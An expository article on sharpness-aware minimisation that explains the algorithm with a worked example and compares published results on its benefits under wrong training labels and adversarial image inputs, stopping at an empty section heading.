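# Sharpness-aware minimisation against wrong labels and adversarial inputs, and its effect on weight norms

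## What does sharpness-aware minimisation do?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until the network makes few errors on its training examples. SAM adjusts them until the network would still make few errors if its weights moved a short distance in the most damaging direction. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to raise accuracy on new data, and reported that it also helps when some training labels are wrong. Later researchers found a smaller benefit against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. It is not obvious why a method that only shifts weights would have either benefit. One proposed explanation is that SAM implicitly penalises large weights, and that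 solutions with small weights are harder to disturb.

### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

A network's weights form one long list of numbers, the vector w. For every training example a loss function gives a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer, and the training loss L(w) is the average of those numbers over all n examples. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction along which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes small steps the other way:

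w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of perhaps 128 examples. Practitioners commonly add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is called weight decay because it adds 2λw to the gradient, so every step also multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ, a number slightly below one.

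Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many weight settings fit the training data perfectly. Some of these settings do much better on new data than others. Since they all have the same training loss, something else in the training procedure must determine which one the network ends up with.

### The objective and the motive behind it

Foret and colleagues replaced the loss at w with the highest loss anywhere within a distance ρ of w:

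minimise over w: max { L(w + ε) : ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ } + λ‖w‖²

The vector ε is a shift of the weights, and ρ is the perturbation radius. Subtracting L(w) from the maximum gives the sharpness at w, which is the most the loss can rise within that radius. A flat solution has low sharpness. The objective is therefore loss plus sharpness plus weight decay. The weight-decay term is outside the maximum and acts on the unshifted weights, as in ordinary training. It would shrink the weights under any optimiser, so testing whether SAM itself shrinks them requires setting this term aside.

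The motive for SAM was the idea, which goes back to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s, that flat solutions should do better on new data. Foret and colleagues supported it with a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how badly a network can do on new data given how it does on its training set. With high probability over the choice of training set, the loss on new data is at most the maximum above plus h(‖w‖²/ρ²), where h is an increasing function. For a network with k weights, h is roughly the square root of k·log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²)/n. The exact form of h depends heavily on the details of the proof, so they replaced this term with the simpler λ‖w‖². In their test, SAM led to flatter solutions than SGD. The largest curvature of the loss at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. Researchers dispute whether flatness is the reason the method works.

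### From the objective to an algorithm

An exact search for the worst shift would have to cover a ball in millions of dimensions. Foret and colleagues took two shortcuts. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so that L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w), and the product ε·∇L(w) is largest when ε points along the gradient and uses the whole permitted length:

ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

SAM's other shortcut is to drop the second derivatives of the loss from the derivative of L(w + ε). They appear because the shift ε itself depends on w, and they take a lot of computation. Without them, SAM uses the plain gradient at the shifted weights. When Foret and colleagues kept the extra terms in one experiment, the test error was slightly worse, and they had no explanation.

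With SGD as the underlying optimiser, one step of SAM runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
3. Rescale it to length ρ, which gives the shift ε = ρg/‖g‖.
4. Compute a new gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at w + ε.
5. Go back to w and update: w ← w − η(g′ + 2λw).

Steps 2 and 4 each need a pass forwards and backwards through the network, so SAM needs about twice as much computation per step as SGD. To keep their comparisons fair, Foret and colleagues allowed the networks without SAM twice as many epochs (passes through the data). Even so, SAM cut the test error of one network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the error of a 152-layer network fell from 20.3% to 18.4%. SAM adds only one setting to tune,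 ρ, and Foret and colleagues found that 0.05 was a good default.

### One update by hand

Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss L = ½(xy)² as the simplest case of a problem with many solutions. The loss is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0, so every point on either axis is a perfect solution, but some are flatter than others. At height y on the vertical axis, the curvature in the x direction is y², so the valley is steep-sided far from the origin and almost level near it.

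This example starts just beside the valley floor, at x = 0.1 and y = 2, with ρ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and no weight decay.

- The gradient is (xy², x²y) = (0.4, 0.02), and its length is 0.4005.
- Rescaling it to length 0.5 gives ε = (0.499, 0.025). The shifted weights are (0.599, 2.025), where the loss is 0.737, up from 0.02.
- The gradient at the shifted weights is (2.458, 0.727).
- The update starts from the original weights: (0.1 − 0.246, 2 − 0.073) = (−0.146, 1.927).

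Plain gradient descent would have moved to (0.06, 1.998) and reduced the loss to 0.007. SAM crosses the valley floor to the other side, where the loss rises to 0.039, but it lowers y by 0.073, compared with 0.002 for gradient descent. Over many steps, SAM moves along the valley towards the flat part.

The true maximum within the radius is about 0.771 here, so the one-step shortcut found most of it. In real networks the shortcut can be much less accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared a single ascent step with a 100-step search. For one ordinarily trained network, the single step underestimated the sharpness by a factor of up to ten. A more thorough search hardly improves test error, though. Foret and colleagues measured 2.77% on CIFAR-10 with either one ascent step or five.

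Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, attribute this to the fact that SAM, as in the example, computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. From plots of the loss around a network during training, they argue that the gradient at the shifted weights gives the direction from the current weights towards high loss more accurately than the local gradient does, so moving the opposite way leads away from high loss more directly. But this direction is still often inaccurate, and after several ascent steps the path may have curved so far that the last gradient gives a worse direction than the first.

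A Taylor expansion shows what SAM penalises. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, write the loss at the shifted weights as

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½ε·Hε

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The middle term penalises steep slopes and the last one penalises curvature. Wang and colleagues argue that the slope term dominates for most of training and that curvature catches up only late, when the gradients have become small. The worked example sits close to a minimum, and there the slope term is 0.20 and the curvature term 0.50. For most of a real training run, on this account, SAM acts mainly as a penalty on the gradient norm.

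### Why SAM rescales the gradient

Step 3 of the algorithm divides the gradient by its length, so the shift always has length ρ. Many theoretical papers leave out the division to make the mathematics easier, and use the shift ρ∇L(w) instead. In the two-weight example, leaving it out makes a large difference near the valley floor. The table shows how much y falls after one step, with the same ρ and η as before.

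| Starting point | Gradient descent | SAM without rescaling | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1, y = 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| x = 0.01, y = 2 | 0.00002 | 0.00018 | 0.052 |

Close to a solution, the gradient almost vanishes, and so does an unscaled shift. SAM still moves the weights the full distance ρ up the valley wall, where the gradient is steep, so it keeps drifting. Dai and colleagues proved that on losses of this family, SAM drifts close to the origin for a wide range of settings, while gradient descent and the unscaled version stop partway.

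Dai and colleagues also found that rescaling keeps training stable. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature is at most β converges if η is below 2/β. Under the same condition, SAM stays close to the minimum, at a distance that grows with ρ. The unscaled version can diverge once η exceeds 2/(β + ρβ²), which falls as ρ grows. To test the drift on a real network, they started an 18-layer network from a deliberately bad solution, with 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 48% on the test set. Test accuracy stayed at 48% with gradient descent but rose with SAM, which kept training accuracy at 100%.

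Andriushchenko and Flammarion had concluded a year earlier that rescaling is unnecessary for better accuracy on new data, since their networks gained from SAM without it. The two findings are probably compatible. The unscaled version may work well in a normal training run if ρ is carefully chosen, while Dai and colleagues' argument is based on what happens when the settings are less well chosen or training begins at a poor solution. Still, a theorem about the unscaled version does not automatically apply to SAM, especially if it concerns behaviour close to a minimum.

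### How many examples share a shift

The objective as written contains one shift ε for the average loss over the whole training set. This is full-batch SAM, which some papers call n-SAM. It would need a gradient over all the data at every step, so Foret and colleagues computed the shift from the current batch instead, which gives mini-batch SAM. A batch can also be split into smaller groups, each with its own shift. At the far end is 1-SAM, with a separate shift for each example:

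w ← w − η · average over the batch of ∇ℓᵢ(w + εᵢ), where εᵢ = ρ∇ℓᵢ(w)/‖∇ℓᵢ(w)‖

and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i.

In practice, SAM works because of the smaller groups. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 in four ways: with no shift, with random shifts, with full-batch SAM and with one shift per 128 examples. Only the last improved test accuracy substantially. Foret and colleagues had already found that accuracy tended to rise as the groups got smaller.

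Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a model has a single weight and two training examples, whose gradients are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so the slope penalty of full-batch SAM is ρ × 1. With a separate shift for each example, the penalty is ρ times the average of 3 and 1, which is 2ρ. Opposing gradients cancel inside a shared shift and cannot cancel across separate ones. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, turned this into a theory. For the unscaled version of SAM with groups of m examples, they derived a penalty of

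(ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m)·V

where V measures how much the gradients of individual examples scatter around their average. Full-batch SAM has only the first term. As m shrinks the second one grows, and SAM pushes harder towards weights at which the examples agree. For SAM with rescaling they found a similar pattern but no such tidy formula.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments ruled out two simpler explanations, that the one-step search is more accurate for small groups and that small groups change the effect of batch normalisation. Group size also affects which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that, for small ρ and η, full-batch SAM reduces the curvature in the sharpest direction, whereas SAM with a batch of one example reduces the average curvature over all directions.

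Terminology varies between papers. Luo and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues use "1-SAM" for training with one example per batch, and that others use m for the number of groups rather than their size. Here, 1-SAM always means one shift per example, whatever the batch size.

1-SAM is computationally demanding because a batch of 128 examples needs 128 differently shifted copies of the weights, and a single processor cannot run the examples through all of them at once. Larger groups are less demanding, and on several processors they add almost no overhead, because each processor can compute a shift from its own share of the batch.

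1-SAM also works poorly with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and spread across the batch. 1-SAM passes each example through its own copy of the weights, so there is no batch to average over. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, found that training became unstable and switched to layer normalisation, which uses the mean and spread within a single example. The switch matters when comparing figures, because results for 1-SAM usually come from a somewhat different network than results for mini-batch SAM.

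### Wrong labels

Label noise means wrong labels in the training set. Examples with wrong labels are called "noisy" and the rest "clean". In the standard experiment, researchers take a well-labelled data set, corrupt a known share of the training labels, train on it and measure accuracy on a test set whose labels are all correct. Baek and colleagues corrupted 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that 1-SAM beat SGD by 17 percentage points in best accuracy, the highest test accuracy at any point in training. Final accuracy, measured at the end of training, can be far lower, because a large network eventually memorises the wrong labels too.

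Studies differ in how the wrong labels arise. The simplest kind is symmetric noise, in which a label changes with probability δ to one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely. With ten classes and δ = 0.3, a label has about a 3.3% chance of changing to any particular wrong class. Asymmetric noise follows fixed confusions between classes, so that some trucks are labelled as automobiles but none as frogs. Under both schemes, every picture of a truck is equally likely to be mislabelled, however clear or blurred it is. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the picture as well as its class.

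Human errors are of this last kind. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers to an image. All three agreed on 60% of the images. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. The researchers also made a harder set by picking a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which produced 40% errors. The errors clustered, with workers mistaking trucks for automobiles or the reverse in roughly 25–30% of cases, and statistical tests showed that the errors depended on the individual image. The resulting data set, CIFAR-10N, lets researchers check whether a method that copes with random flips also copes with human errors.

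A gain under symmetric label noise may not carry over to human error. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced wrong labels by blurring, distorting or otherwise degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. On some of these data sets, two well-known methods for learning from noisy labels failed in ways they did not at comparable noise rates from another source. The percentage of wrong labels is therefore only a partial measure of how hard a data set is.

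### Adversarial inputs and adversarial training

Wrong labels harm a network during training by pulling its weights towards wrong answers, whereas an adversarial input attacks it after training, when the weights no longer change. The attacker takes a test image x that the network classifies correctly and adds a change δ, kept small by a limit r, that makes the network misclassify it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no pixel value may change by more than r. Under an ℓ2 limit, the squared changes to all pixel values may not add up to more than r². A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by 8/255, which is faint but has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rules out that change but allows larger changes to a few pixels than the ℓ∞ limit does.

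Gradient attacks find δ much as SAM finds its weight shift. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeping the weights fixed, and changes the image to increase the loss. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best single step is r∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖, the same formula as SAM's. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is r times the sign of each gradient entry. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, takes many small steps of this kind and brings the image back within the limit after each one.

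Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and limit, so a weak attack overstates it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to guard against this. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack, and counts an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. It needs no tuning, which removes one common cause of weak attacks. Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is therefore more reliable than robust accuracy measured with a few steps of PGD.

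The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images:

minimise over w: average over i of max { ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r }

In the same notation, 1-SAM without its weight-decay term is

minimise over w: average over i of max { ℓ(w + εᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖εᵢ‖ ≤ ρ }

SAM and adversarial training both minimise a worst-case loss, with a separate worst case for each example. Adversarial training changes the image, so the network trains on the same attack it will face later, and this usually takes several extra gradient computations per step. SAM changes the weights instead of the image and needs only one extra gradient computation per step.

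## How much does it help when training labels are wrong?

Foret and colleagues tried SAM on wrong labels because these distort the training loss, and a network whose loss stays low when its weights move might also tolerate that distortion. They ran the standard experiment on CIFAR-10, flipping 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the training labels at random and training ResNet-32, a fairly small image network, for 200 epochs. At 80% noise, plain SGD reached 26.2% test accuracy and SAM reached 77.9%.

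They also ran Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and used published scores for methods designed for noisy labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at each noise rate.

| Method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| SAM | 95.1 | 93.4 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| SAM with bootstrapping | 95.4 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 79.9 |
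| Mixup | 93.0 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 70.2 |
| Loss correction (published score) | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.3 | 74.1 |
| MentorMix (published score) | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 81.0 |

SAM beat every earlier method in the comparison except MentorMix, which combines Mixup with a learned weighting of the training examples. In a bootstrapped version, Foret and colleagues trained one network with SAM, replaced the training labels with its predictions, and trained a second network from scratch on the new labels. This version performed about as well as MentorMix.

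Foret and colleagues chose SAM's perturbation radius, ρ, by accuracy on validation images with correct labels, an advantage many users would not have. They used ρ = 0.1, except at 80% noise, where they used 0.05 because training was otherwise unstable.

### Best or final accuracy

SAM's 52-point lead over plain SGD could arise because SAM learns much more from the clean examples, or because SGD learns nearly as much and then loses it by memorising the wrong labels. The best accuracy reached during training would show only the first effect, while final accuracy mixes the two. Foret and colleagues did not state which they reported, but for plain SGD it was almost certainly final accuracy.

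Two results suggest that the plain SGD network memorised its training labels, including the wrong ones. First, a network that made errors on new images as often as its training labels contained them would score 80, 60, 40 and 20% at the four noise rates, and the SGD scores are only 5 to 9 points higher. Second, Foret and colleagues also ran the bootstrapping experiment with ρ = 0, where SAM reduces to SGD. If the first network had memorised its training labels, its predictions would repeat them, mistakes included, and retraining on those predictions would change nothing. At 40% noise, the second network's error on the validation images was 31.2%, the same as the plain SGD network's error on the test images. At the other noise rates the two errors agree to within half a point.

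The clearest evidence is a later test on the same kind of network with the same noise rates. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explicitly reported maximum test accuracies, with plain SGD reaching 68.4% at 80% noise. *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported similar SGD scores, so those are probably maximum accuracies too.

| Noise rate | Foret: SGD | Foret: SAM | Kwon: SGD | Kwon: SAM | Kim: SGD | Kim: SAM |
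|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 93.4 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 77.0 | 85.4 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 74.3 |

SAM leads by 1.6 to 4.1 points in Kwon and colleagues' runs and by 5 to 8.5 points in Kim and colleagues'. Most of the original lead therefore seems to come from plain SGD getting worse late in training. That matters to anyone who trains for a fixed number of epochs and keeps the last network. But anyone with a clean validation set, like the one Foret and colleagues used to choose ρ, could also use it to decide when to stop SGD, and early stopping would recover much of the difference.

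The two papers' SAM scores also differ, with Foret and colleagues' networks scoring 2 to 8 points above the best accuracy Kwon and colleagues reached with SAM. Kwon and colleagues kept the settings from their experiments on clean data, so their radius may have been too small for noisy labels. In their main experiments, Foret and colleagues split each batch over eight processors and computed a separate shift on each. If they did the same with noisy labels, fewer examples shared each shift. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

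Plain SGD overfits the wrong labels when it trains longer, so its training length affects the comparison with SAM. *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) therefore reports the better of SGD's results at 200 and 400 epochs.

### A lead of 17 points and a lead of two

The size of the gain varies even among studies that report best accuracy. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. Accuracy peaked at 52.5% with plain SGD and 69.5% with 1-SAM, a 17-point lead. They tuned the learning rate for SGD and then tuned only ρ for 1-SAM, so the choice of learning rate did not favour 1-SAM.

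Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, found much smaller gains on CIFAR-100. They averaged the best accuracy over three runs for each of four networks.

| Network | SGD, 25% noise | SAM, 25% noise | SGD, 50% noise | SAM, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 58.2 | 60.7 |
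| WideResNet-40-2 | 67.8 | 69.8 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

SAM leads by about 2 to 3 points throughout. At 50% noise, the scores of some networks had a standard deviation of more than one point between runs, so the differences between networks probably mean little. Luong and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and SAM led by 1.1, 2.5 and 1.9 points with three networks. They also tested ResNet-18 on Mini-WebVision, a set of web images in 50 classes whose labels were noisy when collected, and SAM raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 67.5%.

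The designs of the two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Baek and colleagues | Luong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, 30% noise | CIFAR-100, 25% and 50% noise |
| Examples per weight shift | 1 | 128 |
| Radius ρ | 0.01, tuned | 0.1, fixed |
| Augmentation | None | Random crops and flips |
| Learning rate | 0.01, constant | 0.1, with two tenfold cuts |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
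| Accuracy reported | Best | Best |
| SAM's lead with noise | 17 points | 2 to 3 points |
| SAM's lead on clean labels | 8 points | 1.1 points (ResNet-18) |

The last row explains part of the gap. In Baek and colleagues' set-up, 1-SAM was already 8 points ahead of SGD with no wrong labels, so only about 9 of the 17 points are specific to label noise. The same subtraction for Luong and colleagues' study leaves about 1 or 2 points, though the clean comparison used a smaller network.

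The data set is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because Kwon and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and found a lead of only 1.6 points at 20% label noise and 2.9 at 40%. Both studies report best rather than final accuracy, so that cannot explain the difference either.

A more likely cause is that Baek and colleagues' plain training was weak. They did not augment the images by cropping or flipping them, and their SGD peaked at 52.5% with 30% noise, whereas Kwon and colleagues' SGD reached 87.7% with 40% noise. Even 1-SAM's 69.5% is far below that. Augmentation makes individual images harder to memorise, so a network trained without it has more to gain from any method that limits memorisation. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by running both methods with and without augmentation.

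Both studies used the same weight decay coefficient, but its effect on each step also depends on the learning rate. With the usual implementation, weight decay therefore shrank the weights ten times more slowly in Baek and colleagues' runs than in the first half of Luong and colleagues'. SAM may partly have made up for the missing regularisation. Consistent with this, Baek and colleagues found that explicit penalties on the last layer's weights and inputs closed about half of SGD's gap to 1-SAM. They also found that higher learning rates helped both methods, but SGD with a high rate still fell short of 1-SAM.

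The number of examples per shift is the other strong candidate. Baek and colleagues reported that the gains under label noise were most prominent with 1-SAM. Clean and noisy examples often have opposing gradients, which partly cancel when the examples share a shift. But their comparison of algorithms on the deep network does not include a result for SAM with 128 examples per shift, so it does not separate this effect from the rest of the set-up. Switching to layer normalisation, which 1-SAM required, may also have affected the size of the lead.

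Using more examples to compute the shift can sometimes help. In *VASSO*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025) computed it from a running average of gradients over many batches, with a weight of 20% on the current batch. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 96.4% with 25% label noise, but rose from 75.4% to 85.0% with 75% noise. They argue that a shift from a single batch varies too much to measure sharpness for the data as a whole. At very high noise rates, a steadier shift may help more than a separate shift for each small group of examples.

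Some of SAM's large leads over standard training come from comparing results across papers. *NCSAM* (Xu, Deng and Pang, 2026) lists 35.8% for standard training and 58.5% for SAM on Tiny-ImageNet with 20% noise, an apparent gain of almost 23 points, but the standard-training score comes from earlier work with a slightly different network. Luong and colleagues ran both methods themselves, with slightly more noise, and got 56.5% for standard training and 57.6% for SAM. The SAM scores in the two papers nearly agree, so almost all of the discrepancy is in the scores for standard training. The CIFAR-10 table in *NCSAM* has two rows for standard training, taken from different sources, with scores of 59.3% and 28.9% at 80% noise. A network that had memorised the wrong labels would differ from one that had not by about this much.

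### Radius, network size and amount of data

Foret and colleagues' search for a good radius shows how much the result can depend on it. The table gives the validation error, in per cent, of SAM with bootstrapping. (The original caption calls these numbers accuracies, but they match the errors implied by the test scores.)

| Noise rate | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
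| 20% | 15.0 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| 40% | 31.2 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 40.9 |
| 60% | 52.3 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 | 80.1 |
| 80% | 73.5 | 73.1 | 21.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 89.9 |

The usable range of ρ narrows as the noise rate rises. At 60% noise, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the error from 47.1% to 8.7%, but raising it to 0.2 brings the error back up to 23.3%. At 80% noise, only one of the tested values works well, and with ρ = 0.5 the network does no better than chance.

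Luong and colleagues found that accuracy depended much less on ρ at 25% noise. As ρ rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the best accuracy of ResNet-18 rose from 92.2% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.6% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100. Both were still rising at the largest value, so their results at the standard ρ of 0.1 understate the accuracy SAM can reach by about 1 to 1.5 points. The contrast with Foret and colleagues' table is again consistent with the difference between best and final accuracy. A small change in ρ may determine whether a network memorises the wrong labels before training ends, but have little effect on its earlier peak accuracy.

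An alternative to choosing a fixed ρ is to adjust it during training. *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (2024) presents a method that learns ρ. On CIFAR-10, this method beat SAM with a fixed ρ at all four noise rates from 20% to 80%, with two different networks.

With many classes and very high noise, SAM can do worse than plain SGD. In Xu and colleagues' table for CIFAR-100, SAM leads by about 4 to 6 points at noise rates of 20 to 60%, but at 80% it scores 9.8% and SGD scores 12.3%. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) and *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) report the same reversal. However, all three papers give exactly 28.91% for SGD on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, so they probably share one set of baseline runs and should count as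 a single observation. The 2025 paper attributes the failure to SAM struggling to converge under heavy noise. That explanation would fit the fact that Foret and colleagues needed a smaller radius at 80% noise.

The evidence on network size is mixed. In *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that SAM's advantage over SGD grows with network size, and grows more when more labels are wrong. At the highest noise rate, it rose from 5% to nearly 50%. They also found that the benefit of size depends on sufficient regularisation.

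Baek and colleagues narrowed ResNet-18 to a half and a quarter of its usual number of filters. Both SGD and 1-SAM got worse, but 1-SAM still beat SGD. Luong and colleagues widened the same kind of network and trained it with 50% label noise, and both methods also got worse as width increased. In the widest networks, SAM memorised wrong labels as fast as SGD did.

These results do not necessarily conflict. Accuracy may peak at an intermediate width, because a network that is too narrow cannot learn the clean examples well and a very wide one can easily memorise the mislabelled ones. Shin and colleagues' finding about regularisation may explain why their large networks kept the benefit and Luong and colleagues' did not. However, no experiment has varied width and regularisation together under label noise.

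There is less evidence on how the amount of data affects the benefit. Baek and colleagues trained on 10, 50 and 100% of CIFAR-10 and found that 1-SAM's lead grew with the amount of data. This is evidence against the idea that SAM only helps when data are scarce. 1-SAM was also ahead in a separate test on Flowers102, a small set of flower photographs, with 20% of the labels flipped. However, neither method's test accuracy fell after the network began to fit the wrong labels, so best and final accuracy may be almost the same on small data sets like this.

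### Errors that are not random

Most of these comparisons use symmetric noise, which is the easiest kind for SAM at high noise rates. Luong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with SAM on CIFAR-10 and reached 88.8% accuracy with 50% symmetric noise, 87.3% when the errors depended on the image, and 81.9% with asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the same three kinds of noise was 61.2%, 58.7% and 39.1%.

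The low score for asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100 is to be expected, because half the images of each class carried the label of the next class. The right label and a single wrong one were therefore equally common, so the training labels gave no way to tell which was right. With 50% symmetric noise, the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes, so the right label is still the most common.

Human errors are also harder than random ones. SAM reached 86.3% accuracy on the worst set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, where about 40% of the labels are wrong. It scored higher with 50% symmetric noise, even though more labels were wrong. Luong and colleagues reported no SGD score for comparison, so this result doesn't show how much SAM helps.

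The best evidence for gains under natural label errors comes from Mini-WebVision, because Luong and colleagues trained both networks in the same way. Xu and colleagues give two further comparisons, which are less reliable because their plain-training scores come from earlier papers. On Animals-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals, accuracy is 79.4% for plain training and 82.0% for SAM. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs collected from the web, it is 81.7% for plain training and 86.5% for SAM. These gains are of the same order as the 2.5 points on Mini-WebVision.

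### Comparison with methods designed for noisy labels

SAM nearly matched the best specialised method of its time in Foret and colleagues' table, but more recent comparisons are less favourable to it. Specialised methods now commonly try to identify the mislabelled examples and then ignore or relabel them. DivideMix, for example, discards suspect labels and trains on those images as unlabelled data.

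Xu and colleagues compared SAM with methods designed for wrong labels, using label noise that depends on the image. At a 20% noise rate on CIFAR-10, SAM scored 89.9%, DivideMix 93.3% and CC, which selects clean examples in two stages, 93.7%. At 60%, SAM fell to 51.7%, while DivideMix scored 85.5% and CC 95.0%. On CIFAR-100 at the highest noise rate, SAM scored 38.1% and CC 59.4%. Specialised methods can remove many of the wrong labels from training, whereas SAM trains on all of them.

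The gap is smaller on the two natural data sets. DISC, which selects and corrects labels during training, scored 87.1% on Animals-10N and 89.0% on Food-101N, about 5 and 2.5 points above SAM. Mixup, a simpler method that needs no second gradient, also scored slightly higher than SAM on both.

The ranking of methods under symmetric noise depends heavily on how well SAM is tuned. At 60% noise on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues list 67.2% accuracy for SAM and 87.5% for RegCE, a method built on strong regularisation, while Foret and colleagues' SAM reached 90.5%. Oddly, the SAM accuracy that Xu and colleagues list rises again to 76.9% at 80% noise. Foret and colleagues' radius search has a similar pattern at ρ = 0.05, where the error falls from 47.1% at 60% noise to 21.0% at 80%. The lower SAM scores may therefore come from a radius that was too small for the intermediate noise rates.

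SAM changes only how the weights are updated, so it can be combined with methods that change the labels or select examples. Foret and colleagues' bootstrapping added 0.3 points at 20% noise and 2.0 at 80%. Luong and colleagues tried hard bootstrapping and co-teaching. Hard bootstrapping mixes each training label with the network's current prediction during a single run. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects examples for the other that are probably labelled correctly. The table gives ResNet-18's best accuracy.

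| Data and noise rate | SAM | SAM with bootstrapping | SAM with co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 93.1 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 88.8 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 69.7 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 61.2 | 64.1 | 61.4 |

Bootstrapping helped in all four cases, most of all on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise. Co-teaching raised SAM's accuracy by almost 3 points on CIFAR-100 with 25% noise but lowered it by almost 2 points on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. Co-teaching discards some clean examples along with the mislabelled ones, and this loss may outweigh the benefit when SAM already keeps the network from memorising many wrong labels, though Luong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

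## Why does it favour correctly labelled examples in a linear model?

SAM's lead in best accuracy appears partway through training, before the network has memorised the wrong labels, so any explanation has to account for the course of training and not just the final solution. Baek and colleagues asked how SAM changes the order in which a model learns its examples. They started with a linear model, where SAM can act in only one way and its effect has an exact formula.

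### Early learning and memorisation

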